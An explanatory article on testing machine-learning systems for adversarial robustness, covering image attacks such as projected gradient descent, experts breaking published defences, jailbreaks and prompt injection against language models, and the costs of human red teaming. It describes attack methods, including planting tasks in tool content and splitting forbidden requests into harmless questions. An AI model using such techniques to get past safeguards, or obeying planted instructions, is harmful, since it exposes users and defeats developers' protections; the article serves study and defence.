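# The cost of human testing for adversarial robustness, and the automated alternatives

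## What a test of adversarial robustness measures

A machine-learning system is adversarially robust if it keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. This matters wherever someone gains from the failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the examples of a spammer who wants email to pass a filter and a malware author who wants a scanner to label a program harmless. Researchers first studied the problem mostly in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and have since turned to language models. Experts have usually tested robustness by studying a system and trying to break it. That is slow and expensive, so many researchers now work on automating it. Human and automated testers try to measure the same quantity, which they can almost never compute exactly.

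### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a model fail. For images, it is usually a normal picture with a small change. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy slightly shifted every pixel in a photograph of a panda, in a direction computed from the image classifier itself. The classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon "with high confidence", in OpenAI's description. The shift was about the size of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person cannot see it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already reported such changes, and had found that a change computed for one network could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers are still studying this weakness,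 as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how an invisible change can have such a large effect by starting with a model that multiplies each of its $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with the number of values, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Real networks are more complicated, but the researchers claim that they behave enough like this model for the argument to apply.

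This is also why testing on random inputs is a poor guide to how a system will hold up against an attacker, who looks for failures directly. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

Attackers target language models by writing text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by planting an instruction in material the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The attacker hopes the model will follow the instruction, perhaps by forwarding private files.

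### What the attacker may do

Nobody can test a claim of robustness until its author has stated what the system is robust against. This statement, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

A test may count any wrong label as a successful attack, or only a particular one. A malware author, for example, gains nothing if the scanner flags a harmless program. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that a jailbreak test needs a precise criterion for undesirable responses, a distribution of harmful requests to sample from, and a statement of the conditions under which the attacker works.

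An attacker's capabilities are easiest to define for images. The most common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets $\epsilon$ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. That is eight steps on the 0–255 scale of an image file, small enough that the right label should stay the same. Real attackers need not respect this limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the rule is "highly limited". They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. Text has no equally natural $\epsilon$, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

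Tests of adversarial robustness differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's numerical scores or only its final answer. In either case, the custom in computer security is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, where a defence is any training method, filter or system design meant to keep the model correct. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box attacker with the same goals and capabilities, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

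A black-box attacker also has a query budget, the number of inputs he may submit. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on images at the 8/255 limit generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual. GCG, a well-known automated attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Nasr and colleagues. That comes to 256,000 queries. A service that blocked users after 1,000 queries would stop this attack as run, without making the model any harder to fool. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. For somebody running a service, that effort may be exactly what matters, so a test report has to include the budget.

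### Robust accuracy, and why a test only bounds it

Once the permitted changes are fixed, there is a natural number to ask for. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when each may be altered in the worst permitted way. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ test inputs, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes. Then

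$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{d\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+d)=y_i\right]$$

The bracket with the bold 1 is an indicator that equals 1 if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum runs over all permitted changes, so an input scores 0 if any one of them produces a wrong answer, and 1 otherwise.

The minimum is hard to compute exactly. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and under the 8/255 rule each can take up to 17 settings, from eight steps below the original to eight above. That makes up to roughly $10^{3780}$ candidates. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method avoids an explosion in running time in the worst case. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) still starts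 from the same difficulty.

So testers run an attack, which is a search for one change that causes an error. Suppose the attack settles on the change $d_a$ for some input $x$. The minimum over all permitted changes can be no larger than the value at $d_a$, because $d_a$ is one of them. If the classifier gets $x+d_a$ wrong, the minimum is 0. If the classifier gets it right, the minimum might be 1, or it might be 0 because of another change that the attack missed. The share of test inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Either a robust model or a weak attack can produce a high survival rate.

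Suppose a tester has 100 images, and 60 survive attack A while 35 survive attack B. Robust accuracy is then at most 35%, but the bound may be lower, depending on which images each attack broke. If B broke every image that A broke, 35 images survive both attacks and the bound stays at 35%. If A broke 10 images that B did not, only 25 survive both and the bound drops to 25%. If the two attacks together broke all 100, the bound is zero. The right procedure is to count each image as broken if any attack broke it, as both Carlini and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommend.

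In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on dozens of published defences and found that some classifiers' accuracy varied widely between attacks. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another. A second classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, and one attack failed to change any of those correct answers. The most effective single attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. Only 18.50% of images were classified correctly under all four attacks, compared with the 52.4% its designers had reported.

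Certifying that a model is robust requires a lower bound on its robustness, not just an upper bound. Establishing a lower bound takes a mathematical proof that no permitted change to the input alters the model's answer (certified robustness).

### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse among image attacks is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard. It needs a loss, a number that gets larger as the model gets worse at the input in question. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training a model means adjusting its parameters to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large:

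1. Start from a random point within the permitted set around the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel value, this gives the direction in which a small move would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: if any pixel value has left the permitted set, put it back at the nearest permitted value.
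5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

If a pixel's original value is 120 and the limit is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 112 to 128. If the pixel starts at 125, the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 127 and then to 129, which is out of bounds, so the projection returns it to 128. The attack adjusts thousands of values this way at once. The gradient changes after every round, so the attack takes many small steps. The panda attack took one large step instead. Its inventors designed it for speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns that it does not look for the smallest change that would work.

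Mądry and colleagues' results show how much measured robustness depends on the effort put into the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven rounds of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty rounds. Croce and Hein's four attacks later reduced the accuracy of a network from the same project to 44.04%, which is some evidence that the twenty-round figure was close to the true value.

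It is not always so close. Croce and Hein describe a classifier whose $p_y$ was so near 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero, leaving step 3 with no direction to follow. Dividing the classifier's internal scores by a constant made the attack work again. This division changes none of the classifier's decisions, so the classifier had been no safer before it.

### Static and adaptive attacks

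That repair required somebody to notice what was wrong with the attack and change it. Testing with a static attack set involves no such step, because the tester runs the same saved attacks unchanged against every system. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified. The attacker can use any information about the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then modify the defence, the attacker must take the changes into account.

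Static attack sets cost little to run, and anyone can repeat the test. A defence that fails one is certainly vulnerable, but a defence that passes may be vulnerable too, because the saved attacks predate it and were not designed to beat it. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection. One marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it; the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model does not lose track of it. Against the saved attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, they measured attack success rates as low as 1%. An automated search that adapted its attacks to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Repeating the user's request does not help against one of the successful attacks, which presented the planted task as something the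 model had to do first to fulfil that request.

Adapting an image attack often consists mainly of choosing a suitable loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call this choice the key component of any adaptive attack. Once the loss is chosen, the loop of gradient, step and projection runs automatically. For language models the loop is difficult too, because text consists of separate tokens that can't be shifted by small amounts. Nasr and colleagues regard current gradient-based attacks on text as unreliable and generally recommend methods that propose and revise whole passages.

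### Three jobs

Testing for adversarial robustness, whether by people or programs, requires finding attacks, deciding whether they succeeded, and justifying a conclusion from the ones that failed. The discussion so far has mostly covered finding attacks.

A tester can tell whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by comparing the classifier's answer with the correct label. For a language model, a judge has to read the response and decide. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model, and it can be wrong. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, but this rate depends heavily on whether they count attempts or requests. If a tester tries 10 forbidden requests 100 times each, and exactly one attempt at each request works, the success rate is 1% by attempts and 100%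 by requests. Chouldechova and colleagues find that published studies differ in what they count, which can make their rates impossible to compare.

The last job is the hardest to automate. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works. In the example with 100 images, attacks A and B failed on certain pictures. To claim that these pictures are safe, the tester needs either a proof or a good reason to think that A and B would have found a working change if one existed.

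## What human experts do when they test a defence

When an attack fails, experts judge whether the failure is evidence of robustness by learning how the defence works and asking what an attack would need to beat it. The fullest record of this work comes from Tramèr and three colleagues, who broke thirteen published defences and wrote up each attempt from their first reading of the defence's paper onwards, including the guesses that failed.

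The researchers took thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose each to illustrate a different idea and reported every one they had chosen. By their count, the share of new defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, although they describe three of these thirteen as lacking one. The researchers got past all thirteen using well-known attack techniques, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

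### From reading to attack

Experts first look for signs that the original test was too weak, such as an accuracy that looks too high. One defence combined several classifiers and still got nearly 40% of images right when the attack could change each pixel by half its full range. A change that large can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label reliably, so the attack had to be failing for a technical reason. The researchers found that a chain of operations in the code, including several logarithms, made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the steps responsible, changed the loss and repeated the attack from several starting points. At the usual limit of 8/255, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

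Another defence's code contained a version of projected gradient descent that left the sign function out of its update rule, so the size of each step depended on the gradient's size. A confident classifier's gradient is often 0.00001 or smaller, so the attack hardly changes the input.

Once they have a hypothesis, the researchers write a loss, choose a method for optimising it, run the attack and use whatever goes wrong to revise the hypothesis. Dead ends are normal. One defence used three networks, four scoring terms and random sampling at every classification. The researchers first tried random noise as a quick check, and after a few thousand tries per picture the accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%. The cause was the classifier's own randomness rather than the noise. It misread 5–10% of unaltered digits on any given try, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until it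 failed. The designers could fix that by sampling more, so the researchers kept looking. They compared the four scoring terms, found that only one varied much between classes, and attacked that one. This cut the classifier's accuracy to below 5%, and after further work the attack also got past a detector the designers had added.

### What the attacks had in common

Some advice recurs across the thirteen cases. Testers should keep the attack simple, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. Where possible, they should attack the whole defence at once, including any step that cleans up the picture before classification. If the defence has many parts, they should find the one or two that matter. They should also try optimisers that work in different ways, since close variants of one method tend to fail together. Many designers combine their defence with adversarial training,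 which means training the network on adversarial inputs computed along the way. The attack that computes those inputs has to be strong, or the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

Experts pay the most attention to the loss, which should be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes for a more successful attack. One defence had a separate detector for each of ten classes, and labelled a picture according to whichever detector gave the highest score. Its designers' attack raised the highest score among the nine wrong detectors, which it could do by raising all ten scores together, leaving the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, raised its score relative to the highest of the others, and repeated this for every wrong class. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the defence set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures.

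They had expected this defence to hold, and they could not get much below 37%. They argue that this figure is close to the truth because the defence was simple, its gradients showed no sign of trouble, and doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered the figure by only about one more percentage point. This does not prove the bound is tight, and it could still drop if somebody thinks of a better loss.

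### One case in full: k-winners-take-all

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and an activation function processes the numbers between one layer and the next. The usual choice, called ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets all the others to zero:

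$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces the values 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and $k$ is 2. The function passes on 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If an invisible change to the picture raises the third value to 2.02, the function passes on 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0 instead. The next layer gives each position its own weights, so its result changes abruptly, and this can change which values are kept in the layers after it. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input will very probably change which values are kept.

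Between two jumps, the network behaves like a linear function and has a well-defined gradient, but that gradient describes only the tiny region around the current picture. An attack that follows it lands in another region, where the gradient may point in a different direction. The designers could still train the network by gradient descent, because changing the parameters causes far fewer jumps than changing the picture.

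Xiao and colleagues knew that earlier defences had hidden their gradients and failed. Attackers had beaten randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many trials, and had beaten other defences by substituting a smooth function for the part that blocked the gradient. They argued that their own defence was different because it destroyed the gradient instead of hiding it, and they knew of no smooth substitute.

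Their test on CIFAR-10 seemed to support this. With ordinary training, a ReLU network had 0% accuracy under attack, while a network with the new function had 13.1%. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.6% for ReLU and 50.7% for the new function (50.0% in the version that Tramèr and colleagues quote). The designers ran several gradient attacks and a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial pictures on a different network and then tries them on the target.

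The designers' gradient attacks all relied on the defended network's gradient, which the defence had been built to spoil. Their transfer attack did not need that gradient, but Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. The designers had not tried an attack that queries the defended network directly and uses its outputs to work out how to change the input. They had also stopped their attacks after 20 to 40 steps and had not repeated them from new starting points.

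Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without a trend, and the attack seemed to succeed by luck. So they plotted how the network's scores changed as they moved up to 0.1% away from a picture in a random direction. The plot showed flat stretches broken by sudden jumps. This suggested that the gradient at a single point was useless, but that information gathered over a wider neighbourhood might help.

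Their final attack shifts the picture at random many times, computes the gradient at each shifted copy and takes the average. Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect the direction, it uses

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j,\,y)$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and each $\delta_j$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. The erratic parts of the individual gradients tend to cancel, and what they have in common remains. With $M$ at 20,000 and 100 steps, the attack computes about two million gradients per picture, against a few dozen for one run of the designers' attack.

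Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40% accuracy, so adding the new function removed nearly all of that benefit, probably because the attack used in training had also failed to find strong adversarial inputs. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an independent study of recent defences, points out that the researchers had suggested an attack using only queries would work here too, but did not run one.

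A computer did all the searching in this attack. The people noticed that the loss was behaving strangely, made a plot to find out why, and chose a remedy that fitted the explanation.

### The claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated"

Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and that no tool, "no matter how sophisticated", will be able to evaluate a defence comprehensively. Their main reason is that no single strategy would have sufficed for all thirteen. For instance, averaging gradients worked against k-winners-take-all, but the defence with ten detectors had ordinary gradients, and attacking it required a new loss. They also offer what they call an informal no-free-lunch theorem, which says that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust.

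They also compare their results with those of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, which had been tested on four of the same defences. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that the experts broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to many of the thirteen defences, such as those that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

The study shows that the designers' tests were too weak and that the best automatic suite of 2020 would have missed some of the weaknesses. That isn't enough to support the prediction about all future tools. The no-free-lunch argument concerns an attack that is fixed before anyone sees the defence, so it doesn't directly apply to a program that reads the defence and then writes an attack for it. One could reply that such a program is itself a fixed procedure, so someone could build a defence to defeat it, but the same is true of any particular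 team of experts.

Some of the paper's own cases also look fairly mechanical. One defence trained several networks to disagree with one another, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%. Increasing the number of steps reduced it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, and three repeats reduced it to 7%. A different published attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to 0%. An expert had to suspect that the original attack had stopped too early, but a program could have just tried larger steps and more of them. The study doesn't measure how much of the work was of this kind and how much took insight. It also didn't test a program that forms hypotheses about a defence, which researchers have since tried to build with AI agents.

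### Why language models added human work

In most of computer security, according to Nasr and colleagues, people find the best attacks, with software as an aid. Image classifiers were an exception, because code written by an expert broke their defences far more effectively than anyone could by hand. Researchers expected language models to work the same way and built automated attacks based on the image attacks. These were slow, expensive and hard to tune, and human experts routinely did better.

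One cause is that tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be shifted by small amounts. A gradient attack on text instead adjusts the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It then has to convert the result back to real tokens, and the predicted improvement may disappear. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

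The attacker also lacks a good loss function. No formula measures how harmful a paragraph is, so optimisation-based attacks usually maximise the probability that the model's answer begins with an agreeable phrase. A model can begin that way and then write nothing useful. Many of the most effective attacks rely on meaning. They give the model a role to play, lead up to a request over several turns, or use persuasion that works on people. Rando and colleagues note that optimisers tend to produce gibberish instead.

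Judging whether an attack succeeded also takes human work, and sometimes expertise. A non-expert may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a fault in the scoring. Prompt injection is sometimes easier to judge, since a tester can check whether the model sent an email the attacker wanted sent, but somebody first has to build a realistic environment with working tools.

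Finally, experts often test a whole product. A company may put filters before and after the model, connect it to other software, and change any of this without telling anyone. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a Microsoft team describes its work as going beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone by emulating real attacks on "end-to-end systems". An outside tester who sees only the final answer may not know which component stopped an attack, and so has little information for improving the attack.

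Some researchers think jailbreaks should be an easier problem than adversarial images, because an image classifier must label every image correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. That seems right, and it means a judge who looks at one response at a time can miss a successful attack. Their broader claim, that the best attacks come from people and can't be found by optimisation, is less secure because it is based on the search methods of the time.

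### How a company runs an external red team

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, but practices vary widely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found that important questions about what the term covers remain open. They warn that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the company's account of its own practice. OpenAI has used outside testers for its major models since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022.

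Company staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, based on what the new model can probably do, where earlier models caused trouble and how people are likely to use the product. For each area, they ideally write down who might cause harm, to whom and how. They then choose testers to suit these areas. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias. The company also considers testers' languages, countries and backgrounds, and the testers may then widen or narrow the areas.

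OpenAI must also decide which version the testers get. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what it can do, but not whether the planned safeguards will work. Testers can try the safeguards on a nearly finished version, though it may still lack the public product's monitoring and enforcement. Only the released product has all of these protections, but users already have access to it at that stage.

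Testers receive instructions, which may describe the model and its safeguards, and access to the model in one or more forms. An API, which lets other programs use the model, allows them to run tests in bulk. The consumer product shows them what a user would see, and a special platform can display several answers side by side. Each tester records the prompts and responses, the type of problem, its severity and the reasons for that rating. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that the company asked outside testers to examine its o1 models' resistance to jailbreaks, handling of prompts about planning real-world attacks, uses in natural science, and ability to do AI research.

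Red teaming differs from breaking a published image defence. Tramèr and colleagues had each defence's code and a definite claim to refute, whereas a red teamer often has only an interface and an open-ended brief. A campaign that finds no jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack by someone with full access. But a red teamer can find a failure that nobody had defined in advance. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for this behaviour.

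The company brings in outside experts partly to reduce conflicts of interest, but it still picks them, sets their access and decides what to do about their findings. After a campaign, company staff work out whether each example breaks an existing policy or whether they need a new one. Ahmad and colleagues list other problems. Testers may suffer from spending their days with disturbing material, and early access may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A newly found jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks. As models become more knowledgeable, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

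OpenAI turns some of the findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like those the red teamers had written. In that product, a language model writes the request that goes to the image generator, and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it sufficiently. Such a test is quick to repeat on a later model, but it is a static attack set, based mostly on ideas the testers had during the campaign.

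## What human testing costs

Ahmad and colleagues call external red teaming "resource intensive", in working time as well as money, and say that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. They don't give a price, and published figures tend to cover only part of the cost, often the prize money, so it helps to list the parts before comparing them.

### The parts of one campaign

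One campaign costs roughly

$$C = F + h\,w + m\,g$$

where $F$ is the cost of setting it up, $h$ is the number of hours the testers spend attacking, $w$ is the price of one of those hours, $m$ is the number of outputs that someone has to grade, and $g$ is the cost of grading one. Set-up includes deciding what to test, finding testers, giving them access and building the environment they work in.

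Here is an example with invented numbers. Twenty testers work 20 hours each at $60 an hour, so $h$ is 400. Each tester saves 15 outputs an hour, which makes 6,000 in all. A grader on the same pay spends five minutes on each, so $g$ is $5. If set-up costs $25,000, then

$$C = 25{,}000 + 400\times 60 + 6{,}000\times 5 = 79{,}000$$

The grading costs $30,000 and the attacking $24,000. Testers who work longer also produce more outputs to grade. If they save $r$ outputs an hour, then $m = rh$ and the formula becomes $C = F + h(w + rg)$. In the example, an hour of testing costs $135 including grading, more than twice what the tester is paid.

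If one output in ten is too technical for an ordinary grader, and a specialist at $200 an hour needs half an hour to grade each one, those 600 outputs cost $60,000 to grade. The other 5,400 cost $27,000, so the total cost rises from $79,000 to $136,000 for the same number of attacks.

The formula covers one campaign against one version of a system. It leaves out the cost of fixing whatever the testers find and of repeating the campaign when the system changes.

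### Set-up

Set-up has the fewest published prices of any part of human testing, though some papers show how much work it takes. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, hired ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a university's computer network. They tested a network rather than a model, but the preparations are similar. The researchers recruited through referrals and professional communities, screened applicants by questionnaire, briefed each tester by video call, and gave each one a virtual machine that recorded their actions. The university's disclosure policy protected the testers legally and ruled out destructive actions. The researchers also worked with the university's IT staff to check and repair the weaknesses the testers found.

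Testing language models takes similar work. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters that Anthropic developed to block jailbreaks. They thank HackerOne, a company that runs security-testing programmes, for "substantial operational support" with the human red teaming, and their list of contributions names two people who attacked the filters and a third who supported the programme. In 2025 Gray Swan AI ran a large public contest for attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers put together 44 scenarios by hand before the contest began, each with its own agent, simulated tools, harmful goal and criteria for success.

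### Paying by the hour

Lin and colleagues give a value for $w$ of $60 an hour, the cost of a professional penetration tester, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. They paid their own ten testers a flat $2,000 each and asked for at least 10 hours of work. A tester who stopped at 10 hours earned $200 an hour, and would have had to work about 33 hours to bring the rate down to $60. The price of an expert hour could therefore vary by a factor of three within one study, depending on the contract and how long people chose to work. Neither rate is for someone who knows both how language models fail and how to recognise a dangerous answer in biology.

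Human testing can take many hours. The subtitle of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its filters, mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming". Taken literally, that is at least 2,000 hours, which would cost $120,000 at $60 an hour, before any set-up or grading. An organiser who pays only for successful attacks may spend much less, because testers are not paid for failed attempts.

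### Paying by prize

A competition replaces the term $hw$ with a fixed prize fund, so the organiser knows in advance what the attacking will cost, however many people take part and however long they work. The size of the prize fund is therefore very weak evidence about $h$.

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest of this kind as part of their study of language-model defences. Over 500 people took part, there were 40 challenges, and the researchers put the prizes at $20,000. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and a competitor could take that prize from another by finding a shorter one. The seven highest scorers overall shared $14,600, of which the winner got $8,000. (If all 40 challenges paid out, this adds up to slightly more than the stated total.)

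The prizes came to about $500 per challenge, or $40 per participant. Paying participants $60 an hour would have cost $30,000, 50% more than the prizes, even if each had spent only one hour on the contest. Most of them probably won little or nothing. The prize money also excludes the salaries of the staff who built and ran the contest, and the computing needed to run an agent for every submission.

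The Gray Swan contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, was much larger. It had a prize pool of $171,800, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The prize money comes to less than $3 per successful attack, but the average participant made about 900 attempts. If each attempt took a minute, the participants worked 30,000 hours in total. At $60 an hour, that is $1.8 million, over ten times the prize pool. The one-minute figure is a guess, and some entrants may have submitted attempts by script, as Nasr and colleagues suspect happens in open contests. Still, the low price per attack clearly depends on a great deal of unpaid work.

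Prizes also affect how people use their time. Nasr and colleagues deducted points for every token in an attack to keep competitors looking for new solutions. Competitors in such a contest therefore use some of their hours to shorten attacks that already work, which helps to build a varied collection of attacks but not to measure how long the first success took. Gray Swan's organisers gave separate rewards for speed, the number of successes and the first break of a model.

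### Paying for judgment

Grading all 1.8 million attempts in the Gray Swan contest by hand, at a minute each, would have taken another 30,000 hours. The organisers instead had AI systems make the first judgments and AISI's experts review appeals. Nasr and colleagues similarly used an automatic check of whether the agent had carried out the planted task, with human judges deciding appeals because the check sometimes failed.

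Appeals keep down the cost of human review, but they probably catch only successful attacks that the judge wrongly rejected, since participants have no reason to report failed attacks that it accepted. Gray Swan's organisers filtered the submissions with a stricter AI judge before turning them into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks.

According to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), a developer might be able to pay people to carefully grade a few tens of thousands of outputs while training a model, but not hundreds of millions once the model is in use.

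Another way to save is to move expert work from $g$ to $F$. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the grader gets a list of topics that a full answer to the forbidden question should cover. To count as a success, an answer should cover at least a set number of them, and the grader also considers whether it shows technical understanding and offers concrete steps. Somebody has to draw up the list only once per question, and a less expert grader or a language model can then apply it to thousands of answers. An answer could still cover every topic but contain an error that makes it useless.

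### Expert hours as a measure of robustness

The time experts spend is a cost to the tester, but it can also indicate how hard a system is to attack. If a skilled person needs ten minutes to break one system and a week to break another, the second is harder to attack in a way that matters in practice. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* proposes measuring how difficult it is to find a new adversarial input with a particular style of attack, because very low failure rates are hard to measure directly.

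AISI, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023, measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. A jailbreak counts only if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

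Expert time also varies a lot within a single model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of AISI gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI attributes most of these differences to how much work a company has put into its defences and where it has focused that work. A single expert-time figure for a model would therefore be misleading, because each figure describes a particular kind of request on a particular system.

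The most recent figure comes from a cybersecurity test in the spring of 2026, when AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 do not show a decline, because the two tests covered different subjects and safeguards.

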